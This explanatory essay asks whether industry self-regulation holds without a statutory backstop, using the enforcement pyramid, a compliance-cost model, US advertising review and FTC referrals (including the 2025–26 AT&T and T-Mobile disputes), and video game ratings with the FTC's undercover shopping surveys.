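# Do self-regulatory bodies hold up without a statutory backstop?

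## What a statutory backstop is and how to tell whether a code constrains its members

In industry self-regulation, the firms in a trade write their own rules and judge their own compliance, usually through an organisation they pay for. Medieval guilds regulated the quality of cloth and metalwork this way. Advertisers, video game publishers, newspapers, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers do it now. Researchers have long disagreed about whether firms follow such rules when compliance is expensive and no public authority is ready to act if they don't.

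*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the three companies, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, plan to set up a standards body without government oversight and have not said what enforcement powers it will have. At the end of September 2026, they and three other companies signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

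### Levers, and the forces behind them

A self-regulatory body is an organisation, set up or funded by an industry, that writes rules for the industry's firms and judges whether they follow them. It has three tools. It can impose a sanction, which is a penalty of any kind, from bad publicity to a fine, expulsion or loss of market access. It can refer a firm to a public authority if the firm refuses to take part or comply. It can also appoint outside members, who do not work for the industry, to its governing or judging panel.

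Outside members matter because they guard against capture, which occurs when those who judge an industry come to serve it. In *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how states and industries share regulation, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) saw the same danger in public agencies that cooperate closely with firms. They proposed giving citizens' associations real power in the process. A lay majority on an industry panel is a weaker version of that idea, since the industry may still choose the lay members.

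The levers have little effect if a firm can simply walk away. Several kinds of force can back a code, and they determine what happens to a firm that does.

| Force behind the code | How it reaches a firm that refuses | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can already punish the same conduct | The body refers the firm, and the regulator brings a case under its own statute | The code may be stricter than the statute |
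| A threat of new legislation | Legislators act if the industry's record disappoints them | The new law also burdens the firms that complied |
| A law that adopts the code | A public authority enforces the code's own rules | Firms that help to write the rules have a reason to write weak ones |
| A supervising agency | The law makes membership compulsory, and the agency can approve or overturn the body's rules and penalties | The agency may grow too close to the industry |
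| A private gatekeeper | A card network, retailer or app store stops dealing with the firm | The gatekeeper enforces only what suits its own business |

A statutory backstop is a public authority with legal power to act on the conduct a self-regulatory body oversees when that body fails or a firm defies it. A threat of legislation is therefore only the prospect of a backstop, and a private gatekeeper is a substitute for one. A gatekeeper can still punish a firm quickly and severely, because ending a contract is usually easier than winning a case in court.

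Because that definition refers to "the same conduct," a code can have a backstop for some of its rules but not others, so it makes sense to ask about backstops rule by rule. Suppose an advertising code forbids both deceptive and tasteless advertisements, while the statute covers only deception. The regulator can act against an advertiser who ignores a ruling on deception, but only the self-regulatory body can act against one who ignores a ruling on taste.

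### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote during a debate over whether firms obey the law only under threat of punishment or whether persuasion is enough. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and he came to think that each side was right about some firms some of the time. Managers who are thinking about money will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but those who take their duties seriously resent being treated as crooks and may stop policing themselves.

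Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions. An agency starts at the base, with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. When the firm begins to cooperate, the agency eases off. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most enforcement to happen at the base, because firms know the agency can escalate as far as revoking their licence.

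They drew a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, the state leaves an industry to regulate itself. The next layer is what they call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. The layers above that are ordinary regulation, first with punishments that officials may apply and then with punishments that they must apply. On this theory, self-regulation works best when the state can visibly take the privilege away, and it weakens if the upper layers are removed.

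A severe sanction is not an effective deterrent if it is the only one available. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will use it for almost no violations, and the station's owners know that. Ayres and Braithwaite point to a similar pattern in criminal justice, where juries do not convict for rape if they find the death sentence excessive. The chance of punishment therefore tends to fall as the punishment becomes more severe, unless the agency also has milder measures it can take without political backlash.

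Ayres and Braithwaite are fairly modest about the evidence for the pyramid. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group with enormous powers, such as the power to take over banks or stop production on an oil rig, that almost never used those powers or prosecuted anyone. These agencies may have rarely needed to act because the threat of their powers was enough, but the findings fit just as well with agencies that had stopped doing their job. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the data could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

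### When refusing pays

A simple inequality makes the firm's choice easier to see. Let c be the cost of complying with the code, s the loss that the body's own sanction causes, r the chance that a regulator acts after a refusal, and F the cost to the firm if the regulator does act. Refusing to comply pays when

**c > s + rF**

In an invented example, compliance costs a firm $2m. If the firm refuses, the body can only publish a critical decision, which loses the firm $0.2m in sales. If the regulator then takes up the case, the firm expects to lose another $5m in penalties and legal fees. Compliance is cheaper when 0.2 + 5r is greater than 2, where r is the firm's estimate of the probability that the regulator acts. The firm therefore has to believe that the regulator would act on more than 36% of refusals.

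Each lever changes a different part of this sum. If the body could cost the firm $1m instead of $0.2m, the regulator would need to act only one time in five. Reliable referral raises r, since a regulator is more likely to act on a file that is already assembled. Outside members have a less direct effect. They may make a panel more willing to find against a firm, and without that finding there is neither a sanction nor a referral. If the regulator's action cost the firm only $1.5m, referral could not raise r enough, because even if the regulator were certain to act, the total would be $1.7m, which is still less than the cost of complying.

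A numerical example also illustrates the television problem. Suppose the regulator's only power is to close a business worth $100m, and the owners put the chance of closure at 1 in 100. Their expected loss from closure is $1m. Adding the $0.2m from bad publicity brings the total to $1.2m, which is less than the $2m cost of compliance. If the regulator could also impose a $3m fine, and would do so in half of all cases, the fine would add $1.5m, more than the threat of closure does. The total would then be $2.7m, so compliance would pay.

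The same formula applies when a private gatekeeper takes the regulator's place. A firm that cannot trade without a card network's consent faces a large F, and r may be close to 1 if the network checks routinely.

Firms have to guess r, and it changes with politics. Ayres and Braithwaite report that under President Reagan, US enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982, but had risen to 30% above that peak by 1984, after a public backlash. They also report that the federal workplace safety agency imposed no penalty above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and 57 such penalties in his second. An industry code that relied on either agency would have had a weak backstop and then a strong one within a few years, even though the statute had not changed.

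Firms can also evade a code by delaying compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a firm gains by delaying even when full compliance would be worth the expense, because it can bargain for easier terms and postpone the expense in the meantime. Penalties that rise the longer a firm holds out remove that advantage, but a body that can only publish the same critical decision again has no way to increase the penalty.

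The inequality leaves out a lot. Braithwaite watched nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and when he asked why, managers said that it was the law or that it was best for the residents. Executives also cared about bad publicity far beyond its effect on profit, which makes s larger than the financial loss alone. People within a firm can also disagree about safety. Mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay for fixing, and ask the inspector to insist on it. A backstop can therefore work by strengthening the people inside a firm who already want to comply, while a self-regulatory body with no power to insist has less to offer them.

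### Free riders and a shared reputation

A threat of new legislation should be treated separately because it applies to the whole industry. Customers and politicians often cannot tell firms apart, so a scandal at one damages them all, and a firm that cuts corners free-rides on the reputation its competitors maintain.

Another invented example shows how far one firm's interest can differ from the industry's. Fifty firms face a possible law that would cost each of them $10m. A firm that ignores the code saves $2m but raises the chance of the law by two percentage points. This adds only $0.2m to its own expected losses, so on a narrow view of its own interest it should ignore the code. But the other 49 firms together lose an expected $9.8m, so the industry would be far better off if the firm complied.

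This gives the other firms a reason to pay for a body with real sanctions, and Ayres and Braithwaite observe that governments can often recruit trade associations to discipline members who free ride on the industry's regulatory future. In *responsive regulation*, a later account on his website, Braithwaite adds a more hopeful mechanism, in which leading firms go beyond the existing standard and then pull the laggards up towards it. The number of firms also matters. In an industry of three firms, a single refusal might raise the chance of legislation by thirty percentage points, which would cost the refusing firm $3m and make compliance worthwhile without any sanction from the body. But this effect depends on legislators being willing to act, and it disappears in small and large industries alike once firms stop expecting legislation.

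### What counts as evidence

The nursing homes that complied without any threat also show why a code's effect is hard to judge. If a firm would have met the standard anyway, its compliance is not evidence that the code changed its behavior.

Self-regulatory bodies often publish a compliance rate, the share of firms, products or decisions that meet a rule. The rate means little unless readers know which group the body counted. Suppose 90 of an industry's 200 firms already meet a standard. A new body turns the standard into a code, and 80 firms join, of which 76 already meet the standard and 4 do not but want the reputation that comes with membership. The body can truthfully report that 95% of its members comply, but the rate across the industry is still 45%. The four firms that joined for the reputation are a mild case of adverse selection, the tendency of a code without sanctions to attract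 firms that do not meet its standard. Researchers have measured this tendency in the chemical industry.

Easy rules have much the same effect. If a code requires every firm to appoint a safety officer and every firm already has one, every firm complies from the first day. A compliance rate can also look high because the body decides very few cases. Suppose a panel rules against 30 advertisements in a year and the advertisers withdraw 29 of them, a compliance rate of 97%. If the industry ran 10,000 advertisements and a fifth of them broke the code, the panel dealt with only 30 of the 2,000 breaches. The 97% covers only the firms the panel caught and is almost no guide to how the rest behaved.

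Better evidence starts by comparing members with similar firms that are not under the code. If members cut their pollution by 10% over five years and similar outsiders cut theirs by 15%, the members' improvement is not evidence that the code worked. But firms choose whether to join. Members may have been cleaner from the start, or may have joined because they were in trouble, and a careful study has to allow for that.

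Comparing each firm with its own past, before and after the code, deals with part of this problem. This comparison is weak when something else changed in the same years, such as a new technology or law. The strongest studies of codes combine the two methods and test whether members changed more than outsiders did after the code came in.

Researchers and public agencies can also test compliance themselves, by sending a teenager to buy a product that the code reserves for adults or by checking a random sample of advertisements against the rules. These tests find breaches that nobody complained about, and the industry does not choose the cases. A single test shows how often firms currently break a rule, but not whether they would break it more often without the code. Repeating the test over several years, or running it on both members and non-members, can begin to answer that question.

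Referrals are the hardest evidence to interpret. A body that has referred nobody to a regulator for ten years may have a backstop so credible that no firm dares to refuse, or it may have stopped looking for offenders. The pyramid theory predicts few severe cases where enforcement works well, but there will also be few where enforcement has collapsed, so the count alone is inconclusive. A better test is to compare how firms behaved before and after the force behind a code changed while the code stayed the same, as when a regulator loses a power or a large retailer begins to insist on compliance. Failing that, one can look for a firm that openly refused to comply and find out what consequences it faced.

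## Advertising review in the United States and referral to the Federal Trade Commission

In 1971 the American advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD), which judges whether national advertisements are truthful and accurate, and the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), which hears appeals. BBB National Programs (2021), the nonprofit organisation that runs both, traces them to the consumer movement's criticism of advertising in the 1960s. Their statutory backstop is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that can investigate deceptive advertising and take advertisers to court.

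NAD is a favourable case for the theory that self-regulation works when a regulator can step in. It rules on truth and accuracy and does not review taste, morality or political advertising, so the FTC could in principle pursue almost any breach of NAD's code.

### From challenge to compliance check

Anyone can complain to NAD, and its staff can open cases, but most challengers are competitors of the advertiser, according to AT&T Mobility's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against BBB National Programs. Under BBB National Programs' current rules, *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), a competitor pays $8,000 to $48,000 to file an ordinary case, depending mainly on its revenue. Companies pay because a ruling can stop a rival from luring away their customers. NAD therefore has firms with the money and motive to look for breaches,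 which many self-regulatory bodies lack.

Rivals have little reason to challenge a claim that harms consumers but doesn't take sales from them, so NAD has to find those advertisements itself, with a small staff. Its professional staff consisted of a director and six to seven attorneys in 2015, when a group of advertising lawyers and companies reviewed its work for the American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*.

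In an ordinary case, the advertiser has 15 business days to send NAD the evidence for its claims. The challenger then has 10 business days to reply, and the advertiser has another 10 to answer. NAD meets the parties within the next 15 and issues its decision within 20 business days of the last meeting. A case that uses all the time allowed takes 70 business days, or 14 weeks, and longer if NAD asks for more evidence. Disputes about a single, simple issue can use a fast track. Speed matters because many campaigns are short, and an advertiser whose campaign has ended by the time NAD rules gives up almost nothing by promising to drop the claim.

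An advertiser that loses has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. It has a right to appeal, for a fee of $27,000 to $38,500, but a challenger needs permission from the NARB's chair. An appeal panel normally has five members: three from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. Members may not sit if their employer competes directly with the product in dispute. Three votes decide a question, so the three advertiser members can outvote the other two. In a fast-track appeal, the chair may choose a panel with no public member.

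The public member's effect is hard to see. The NARB convenes about 10 to 17 panels a year, about 35% of the cases that advertisers could appeal, according to *What is the Appeal of an Appeal?* (2023), a podcast episode about the board. ANA's *Trust the Process?* (2019), conference material from an advertisers' trade association, covers 50 NARB decisions since 2013 and reports that none entirely overturned NAD, although some did so in part. Rivalry between the firms probably does more than the public seat to guard against capture. Advertisers that bring cases against one another have no common interest in lenient rulings, because leniency towards one firm harms another.

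If an advertiser ignores a complaint, NAD issues a press release saying that the advertiser did not respond. After five more business days, NAD can send the file to a public authority, usually the FTC, and alert the media that carried the advertisement. It can also refer an advertiser that takes part but rejects the decision. If an advertiser promises to comply, NAD may later check its compliance, and the advertiser then has 10 business days to report what it has changed. If it has made no "bona fide attempt" to comply, the rules call for a referral. But the advertiser can instead petition NAD to reopen the case on new evidence, for an initial fee of $5,000, which pauses the check until NAD decides on the petition.

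NAD has also begun to refer advertisers to state attorneys general and social media platforms. *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*, an article by the law firm Olshan, describes a challenge to Problem Pregnancy, a pregnancy counselling centre whose advertisements suggested that it offered abortions. The centre did not respond, so NAD referred it to the Massachusetts attorney general and to the platforms that carried the advertisements. Meta and other platforms have agreed to enforce their own advertising standards when NAD refers a case. Their involvement adds private enforcement to the public backstop, although each applies its own policies, which may not match NAD's decision.

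### What the compliance rate counts

Advertising lawyers usually put compliance with NAD's decisions at 95% or slightly higher. Olshan puts the figure at 97% and attributes it to the threat of referral, but does not define it. Such a rate presumably covers advertisers that received a decision and said they would follow it. That would leave out advertisers that refused to take part and misleading advertisements that nobody challenged.

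The 97% figure cannot be the share of all challenged advertisers that cooperated, because ANA found 65 referrals against 664 decisions from 2010 to 2016, or about one for every ten decisions. In 2017 and 2018, NAD made 31 referrals, 19 for refusing to take part and 12 for other reasons, mainly refusing to comply. If NAD continued to decide about 95 cases a year, those 12 referrals amount to about 6% of decisions, which gives a rough compliance rate of 94%. Including the 19 advertisers that refused to take part lowers the rate to about 84%.

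Even 84% may overstate NAD's effect, because it is based on promises to comply, which NAD does not routinely follow up. NAD can open a check on its own initiative, but a rival that is still losing customers is more likely to notice that a claim has come back. Some advertisers would also drop a weak claim without NAD, once a competitor's lawyers wrote to them.

### What the FTC does with a referral

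In an article for the legal news service Law360, NAD staff attorney Alexander Goldman counted the outcomes of referrals that the FTC had closed. BBB National Programs reposted the article.

| Outcome of the referral | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser returned to NAD | 9 | 4 |
| The advertiser changed or dropped the advertising | 5 | 9 |
| The FTC investigated and then closed the case | 1 | 2 |
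| The FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| Total closed cases | 19 | 19 |

Goldman concluded that companies are unwise to refuse, because the FTC "resolved" 15 of the 19 cases in each period. He worked for the body whose backstop he was assessing, and he wrote the article to persuade companies to take part. He also left out cases that were still open or in which the FTC decided it lacked jurisdiction.

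Those exclusions could greatly raise the share of cases with some result. ANA counted 31 referrals in 2017 and 2018, 12 more than the number of closed cases Goldman counted. The two groups do not match exactly, because the FTC may close a case years after NAD refers it. But if 12 further referrals had produced no response, that share would fall from 79% to 48%.

The exclusion for jurisdiction leaves out a relevant episode. ANA reports that T-Mobile and Verizon, which had taken part in nine and 24 earlier cases, refused to take part while there was doubt about the FTC's power over phone companies. In February 2018, the FTC declined to review the T-Mobile referral on its merits because the Federal Communications Commission had jurisdiction over the conduct. Both companies later took part in NAD cases again. NAD's code had not changed when they withdrew, which suggests that the doubt about the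 FTC's power was the reason. But two firms are a small sample, and they may have had other reasons.

Goldman's figures can also be used in the previous section's inequality, in which a firm gains by refusing when c > s + rF. If "resolved" is read as "acted", r is 15/19, or 0.79. For the hypothetical firm with a publicity loss (s) of $0.2m and possible penalties and legal fees (F) of $5m, refusing would then cost an expected $4.15m. Complying would cost $2m (c), so the firm should comply.

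That calculation treats a response from the FTC as a punishment. None of the four outcomes in Goldman's table is a fine or a court order. In 13 of the 38 cases, the advertiser went back to NAD, which it could have done without a referral. In another 14, it changed or dropped the advertising, which is roughly what NAD would have asked for. So the $5m figure for F is far too high for a typical referral.

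It is more realistic to suppose that a firm that refuses has a 27 in 38 chance, or 71%, of having to bear the cost of compliance anyway, only later. It also pays some legal expenses, L. Refusing then pays when

**c > s + 0.71c + L**

With c at $2m and s at $0.2m, refusing is cheaper as long as legal expenses stay below about $0.38m. This omits whatever the firm earns from the claim while the case is pending, which makes refusing more attractive still. On the other hand, a firm that returns to NAD may win its case, and a firm under investigation may have to hand over documents about much more than one advertisement. In most of Goldman's cases, though, the FTC's involvement left the advertiser roughly where it would have been if it had cooperated.

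When a case is referred to the FTC, staff always begin by encouraging the advertiser to return to the National Advertising Division, according to the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), citing Mary Engle, then associate director of the FTC's advertising division. Staff review the claims in more depth only if the advertiser still declines. ANA finds it unsurprising that referrals seldom end in enforcement, because many of the disputes would not normally interest the FTC.

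Contact from the FTC is often enough to make an advertiser cooperate. NAD referred the appliance maker Conair in May 2018 over the slogan "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen", and the FTC closed the matter two months later because Conair had agreed to drop it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC* reports that The Coldest Water, which NAD had referred over its social media advertising, agreed to cooperate about a month after its referral. But a firm can also decline to take part in NAD's review. Labdoor, a website that ranks dietary supplements, did so in 2017, and the FTC closed the case eight months later after looking at information that NAD had never seen. Labdoor may well have had good evidence for its claims, so its case does not prove that the regulator is weak.

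The COORGA Nutraceuticals case shows how severe the result of a referral can be. COORGA sold a supplement with "gray elimination" claims, and NAD referred it on December 20, 2013. The FTC sued in a federal court in Wyoming in May 2015, almost 17 months later. In September 2016 the agency announced that the defendants had agreed to injunctions and a $391,335 payment. Goldman cites the case in a footnote about how long referrals can take, but does not say whether or where it appears in his totals. If it was one of the 38, the chance of a financial penalty was under 3%. The delay also weakens the deterrent, since a company could keep selling for most of three years before it paid anything. For a business that depended on one product claim, however, the injunction may have hurt more than the payment.

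Referrals rose while some of the FTC's replies became less threatening. NAD referred about nine cases a year from 2010 to 2016, then 15 in 2017 and 16 in 2018. In March 2018 the FTC took three days to decline a referral about the face serum Perfect Prime, citing "resource allocation and enforcement priorities" among other factors. It gave similar reasons that year for taking no action against the vitamin company Pharmavite and the television maker LG. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s April Closing Letters* (2020), the FTC cited resources and priorities again in April 2020 when it declined to act against ConsumerTrack, which had refused to take part in a case about "free" credit scores.

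Engle denied that the FTC's attitude had changed and said the new commissioners believed in enforcement. Laura Brett, who ran NAD, attributed the increase in referrals to a handful of newcomers that did not know the system. Goldman's data partly support her, since two-thirds of the referrals in 2017 and 2018 involved advertisers that had never taken part in a case. ANA thought advertisers were responding more to a perception of a weaker FTC than to a careful estimate of the odds. That perception lowers r even if the FTC's policy stays the same.

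### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On October 23, 2025, AT&T launched a television campaign in which the actor Luke Wilson displayed a mock newspaper with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". AT&T added in a press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its marketing 16 times in four years. (The 16 include two occasions when two rivals challenged the same claim and NAD announced a decision for each challenge.) NAD's rules forbid the parties to a case from using its decisions for promotion. The next day, BBB National Programs (2025) announced that AT&T had broken those rules and demanded that it withdraw the campaign material.

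AT&T sued BBB National Programs in a federal court in Texas on October 30. It argued that it had never signed a contract binding it to NAD's procedures, that taking part in one case could not silence it permanently, and that the First Amendment protected accurate statements about public decisions. It also alleged that NAD rarely referred companies that defied it, and that T-Mobile kept misleading advertisements on the air for months by asking for extensions and delaying changes. These are AT&T's allegations, made in a dispute that also involved a rival.

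AT&T said that NAD's accusation had led several television networks to pause the commercial. If so, private broadcasters imposed the heaviest sanction in the dispute within days, before any court had considered whether NAD was right. The rule at issue protected NAD's own process rather than consumers, since NAD had not found the commercial false.

The argument about contracts affected other cases because NAD cannot compel anyone and relies on participants' agreement to its rules, including the rule that they keep each other's evidence confidential. T-Mobile soon refused to take part in a separate case, in which AT&T had challenged its claims about 5G network capacity. MediaPost's *T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding* reports that T-Mobile said it supported NAD but had "serious confidentiality concerns" about sharing information with a company that denied being bound. On December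 10, NAD announced that it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC, state attorneys general and the platforms that had carried the claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

Eight days later, BBB National Programs retracted its demand to AT&T "in all respects", according to Keys's *BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot* (2025). It now accepted that the commercial drew on public information and not on any specific NAD decision, and that its policies did not prevent networks from showing the commercial. AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, so no court ruled on whether the procedures bind participating companies. A T-Mobile spokesperson quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) said AT&T had made it clear it would bury a small nonprofit in expensive litigation.

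That is a competitor's interpretation, and BBB National Programs may have concluded that it had misread its own rule. Either way, the dispute showed that enforcement is also costly for the self-regulatory body, whereas the inequality includes only the firm's costs. A large company can raise the body's costs by suing. NAD also had no real backstop for this rule, because AT&T's statement was not obviously deceptive and a referral to the FTC over the use of NAD's name would have been little help.

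The other T-Mobile dispute concerned ordinary price claims, which the FTC could pursue. According to AT&T's account of NAD's public announcements, NAD found in November 2022 that T-Mobile had no support for a broad claim that families would save 20% compared with its rivals. NAD or the NARB faulted later versions of the claim in November 2024, January 2025 and May 2025. In the 2025 cases, the objection was that T-Mobile's savings figure included the value of streaming services and other benefits, while viewers would expect a comparison of phone plans alone.

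The last of those decisions came from a challenge by Verizon. T-Mobile appealed and lost, then said it disagreed with the panel but would comply. Verizon asked for a compliance check, and in October 2025 the NARB recommended further changes, which T-Mobile accepted. T-Mobile then advertised savings of "up to 20%" with a new disclaimer, and Verizon asked for a second check. On January 22, 2026, the NARB concluded that T-Mobile had made no bona fide attempt to comply (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026). T-Mobile maintained that it had acted in good faith, had already withdrawn several of the advertisements and was now making materially different claims.

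If the compliance rate were based on advertisers' statements, T-Mobile would have counted as compliant twice during this dispute, in the summer and again in October.

The NARB had decided to refer T-Mobile to the FTC, but held the referral back after T-Mobile received the decision and said it planned to petition NAD to reopen the case with new evidence. Under the written rules, a petition suspends a compliance check that is still under way. Here the NARB had already reached its finding, and T-Mobile had only announced that it would file a petition. The NARB had a legitimate reason to wait, since new evidence might have supported the claims. But the option to reopen also gives an advertiser an easy way to postpone the one sanction that involves a public authority. In 2018, LG also dropped its appeal and petitioned to reopen its case, and NAD referred it to the FTC only after rejecting the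 petition, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC declined to act two months later.

In February 2026, Verizon sued T-Mobile in a federal court in Manhattan without waiting for the FTC. It sued under the Lanham Act, which allows companies to sue competitors for false advertising. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Verizon sought triple damages and alleged that T-Mobile was repeating claims similar to ones the NARB had already rejected. T-Mobile replied that its advertising was "literally truthful", according to RCR Wireless' *‘Literally truthful’ claims*. *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026) reports that by the end of March a court had ordered T-Mobile to stop its "Save Over $1,000" campaign.

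The litigation produced a legally binding order in about two months, after a NAD decision, an appeal and two compliance checks had produced only recommendations. The campaigns were not identical, and Verizon may have had an easier case because NAD and the NARB had already worked through the issues. Even so, in disputes between large competitors, an advertiser has to fear the courts as well as the FTC. In the inequality, r should therefore include the chance that a rival sues, and F should include an injunction and damages. Smaller competitors may not be able to afford such a suit, and consumers cannot rely on one when no competitor has lost sales.

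T-Mobile has not abandoned NAD altogether. In March 2026 the NARB ruled against some of T-Mobile's satellite coverage claims in a case AT&T had brought, and the company said it would comply, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue or Modify Certain T Satellite*. T-Mobile apparently still saw some value in a forum it had refused to use three months earlier. It regularly brings and defends cases there, so it has more to lose than a newcomer would if the system collapsed.

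Kalshi, an online prediction market, had less reason to cooperate. According to Kelley Drye, NAD opened an inquiry as part of its own monitoring to find out whether influencers who promoted Kalshi disclosed their connection with the company. Kalshi did not take part, and NAD referred it to regulators on June 8, 2026. A Kalshi spokesperson said the company complied with all applicable advertising laws, according to MediaPost's *NAD Refers Kalshi To FTC Over Influencer Ads* (2026). Since the inquiry did not come from a competitor, there is no obvious counterpart to Verizon to take the matter to court, and the outcome depends much more on what public authorities and platforms do.

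It is unclear what the FTC has done with either referral. Its most recent public letters as of March 2026 included none about T-Mobile, but that is weak evidence of inaction, because an investigation can stay open for years before the agency announces a result. The FTC also notes that it can still act later when it decides against immediate enforcement after a referral. The letters it sent between 2018 and 2020, under earlier leadership, remain the clearest evidence about its resources and priorities. An advertiser deciding today whether to refuse therefore has to estimate r largely from old cases, most of which involved small companies.

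## Video game ratings and loot box labels

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. The Senate held more hearings in 1994, and the two senators introduced a bill, which Congress never passed, to create a federal rating commission unless the industry created its own system. Game publishers formed a trade association, which founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that same year with five age categories and 17 content descriptions, according to ESRB's *Our History*.

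The ESRB began under a threat of legislation, and no federal law requires its ratings. Publishers must tell the board what is in their games, and shops are supposed to refuse to sell games rated M ("Mature", for ages 17 and over) to anyone younger. The publishers' duty is much more strongly enforced.

### How the board rates games and punishes publishers

The publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language and gambling, and sends the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) a video that includes the game's most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. The publisher can accept the result or change the game and submit it again. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything. ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes a quicker method for games sold only as downloads, in which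 the developer's answers to a questionnaire produce the rating automatically. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a joint venture of rating boards in several countries, runs that system.

Both methods rely on publishers to be honest. The ESRB introduced fines and other sanctions in 2000 and raised the maximum fine for hiding relevant content to $1 million in 2006. That year its president, Patricia Vance, said the board could also suspend a publisher's access to ratings or make the publisher pull advertisements, put stickers on boxes or recall a product, according to Slashdot's *ESRB Outlines Publisher Fines*.

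Suspension is probably the most serious of these sanctions because most retailers refuse to stock unrated games, and the console makers Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo, which control what runs on their machines, also require a rating. In the inequality from the first section, a publisher that defies the board faces a large loss (F) that is close to certain (r near 1). The requirement is easy for retailers and console makers to maintain, since almost every publisher already has its games rated, and it gives them an answer when parents complain.

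In July 2005 the ESRB changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from M to Adults Only, after players found a way to unlock sexually explicit scenes that the publisher, Take-Two, had left on the disc. Within days, large chains that did not sell Adults Only games took it off their shelves. FTC commissioner Harbour told a meeting of advertisers that the FTC had opened an inquiry into the game's advertising (*Helping the FTC Help You*, 2005). The FTC settled with Take-Two the following year without a fine. The inquiry shows that the FTC can provide a statutory backstop against misleading ratings by treating them as deceptive advertising, but no such backstop exists for the sale of an honestly labelled M-rated game to a 14-year-old.

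### The undercover shopping surveys

The FTC nevertheless tested how often shops sold M-rated games to children. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, it began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy the games.

| Survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game | Shop visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | – |
| 2001 | 78% | – |
| 2003 | 69% | – |
| 2005–06 | 42% | 406 |
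| 2008 | 20% | 253 |
| 2009 | 20% | – |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 278 |
| 2012 | 13% | – |

The totals for 2008 and 2010–11 are sums of the visits the FTC listed for each chain. Its summaries of the other rounds, except 2005–06, give only percentages. If the visits were random samples, the margin of error would be about five percentage points in 2005–06 and 2008, and four in 2010–11, which is too small for chance to explain the overall fall.

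Part of the fall from 42% to 20% came from a change in the mix of shops visited. In 2005–06, the FTC visited 306 national retailers, which sold to 35% of the children, and 100 local or regional ones, which sold to 63%. All 253 visits that the FTC (2008) listed two years later were to eight large chains. The like-for-like fall was therefore from 35% to 20%. Local shops may have improved too, but the later surveys cannot show whether they did.

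The FTC ran similar tests on other products with voluntary age ratings or warning labels, which allows a rough comparison. The 2003 figures below come from Harbour's speech, and the 2009 and 2012 figures come from the FTC (2011) and the FTC's announcement of its 2012 survey.

| Product | 2003 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 69% | 20% | 13% |
| R-rated DVDs | 81% | 54% | 30% |
| CDs with a warning for explicit content | 83% | 72% | 47% |
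| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 36% | 28% | 24% |

All four products became harder for children to buy, although no federal law banned any of the sales. The surveys are a plausible common cause, because the FTC published each chain's results by name and reported to Congress. But they cannot be the whole explanation for games, where enforcement improved much sooner. In 2008 Best Buy sold M-rated games to 20% of the children and R-rated DVDs to 62%. At Target the figures were 29% and 65%. Each chain faced the same federal scrutiny for both products, so retailers must have had some further reason to be strict about games.

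The ESRB Retail Council, which the board and leading retailers set up in 2006, may explain some of the improvement between 2006 and 2008. According to the ESRB, council members agree to display signs about ratings and to undergo two mystery-shopper audits a year. The council came too late to explain the earlier progress, when the share of sales staff who asked a child's age rose from 15% in 2000 to 50% in 2005–06.

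The other possible explanation is the threat of legislation. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors, while legislators paid less attention to DVDs and CDs. Federal courts kept blocking these laws, so shops had little reason to expect fines, but the industry still had a reason to want good survey results, which it could use to oppose the laws. PC Invasion reported that after the 2010–11 survey, the head of the retailers' trade association cited the numbers as evidence that California's game law was unnecessary. The two explanations are hard to separate because fear of legislation may have led the industry to set up the audits.

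The surveys also left out a growing part of the market. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes a test of six retailers' websites, all of which let a buyer pay for an M-rated game with a gift card that anyone could buy with cash. Three of the sites asked customers to certify their age, but a child could lie. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

### What happened after the Supreme Court removed the threat

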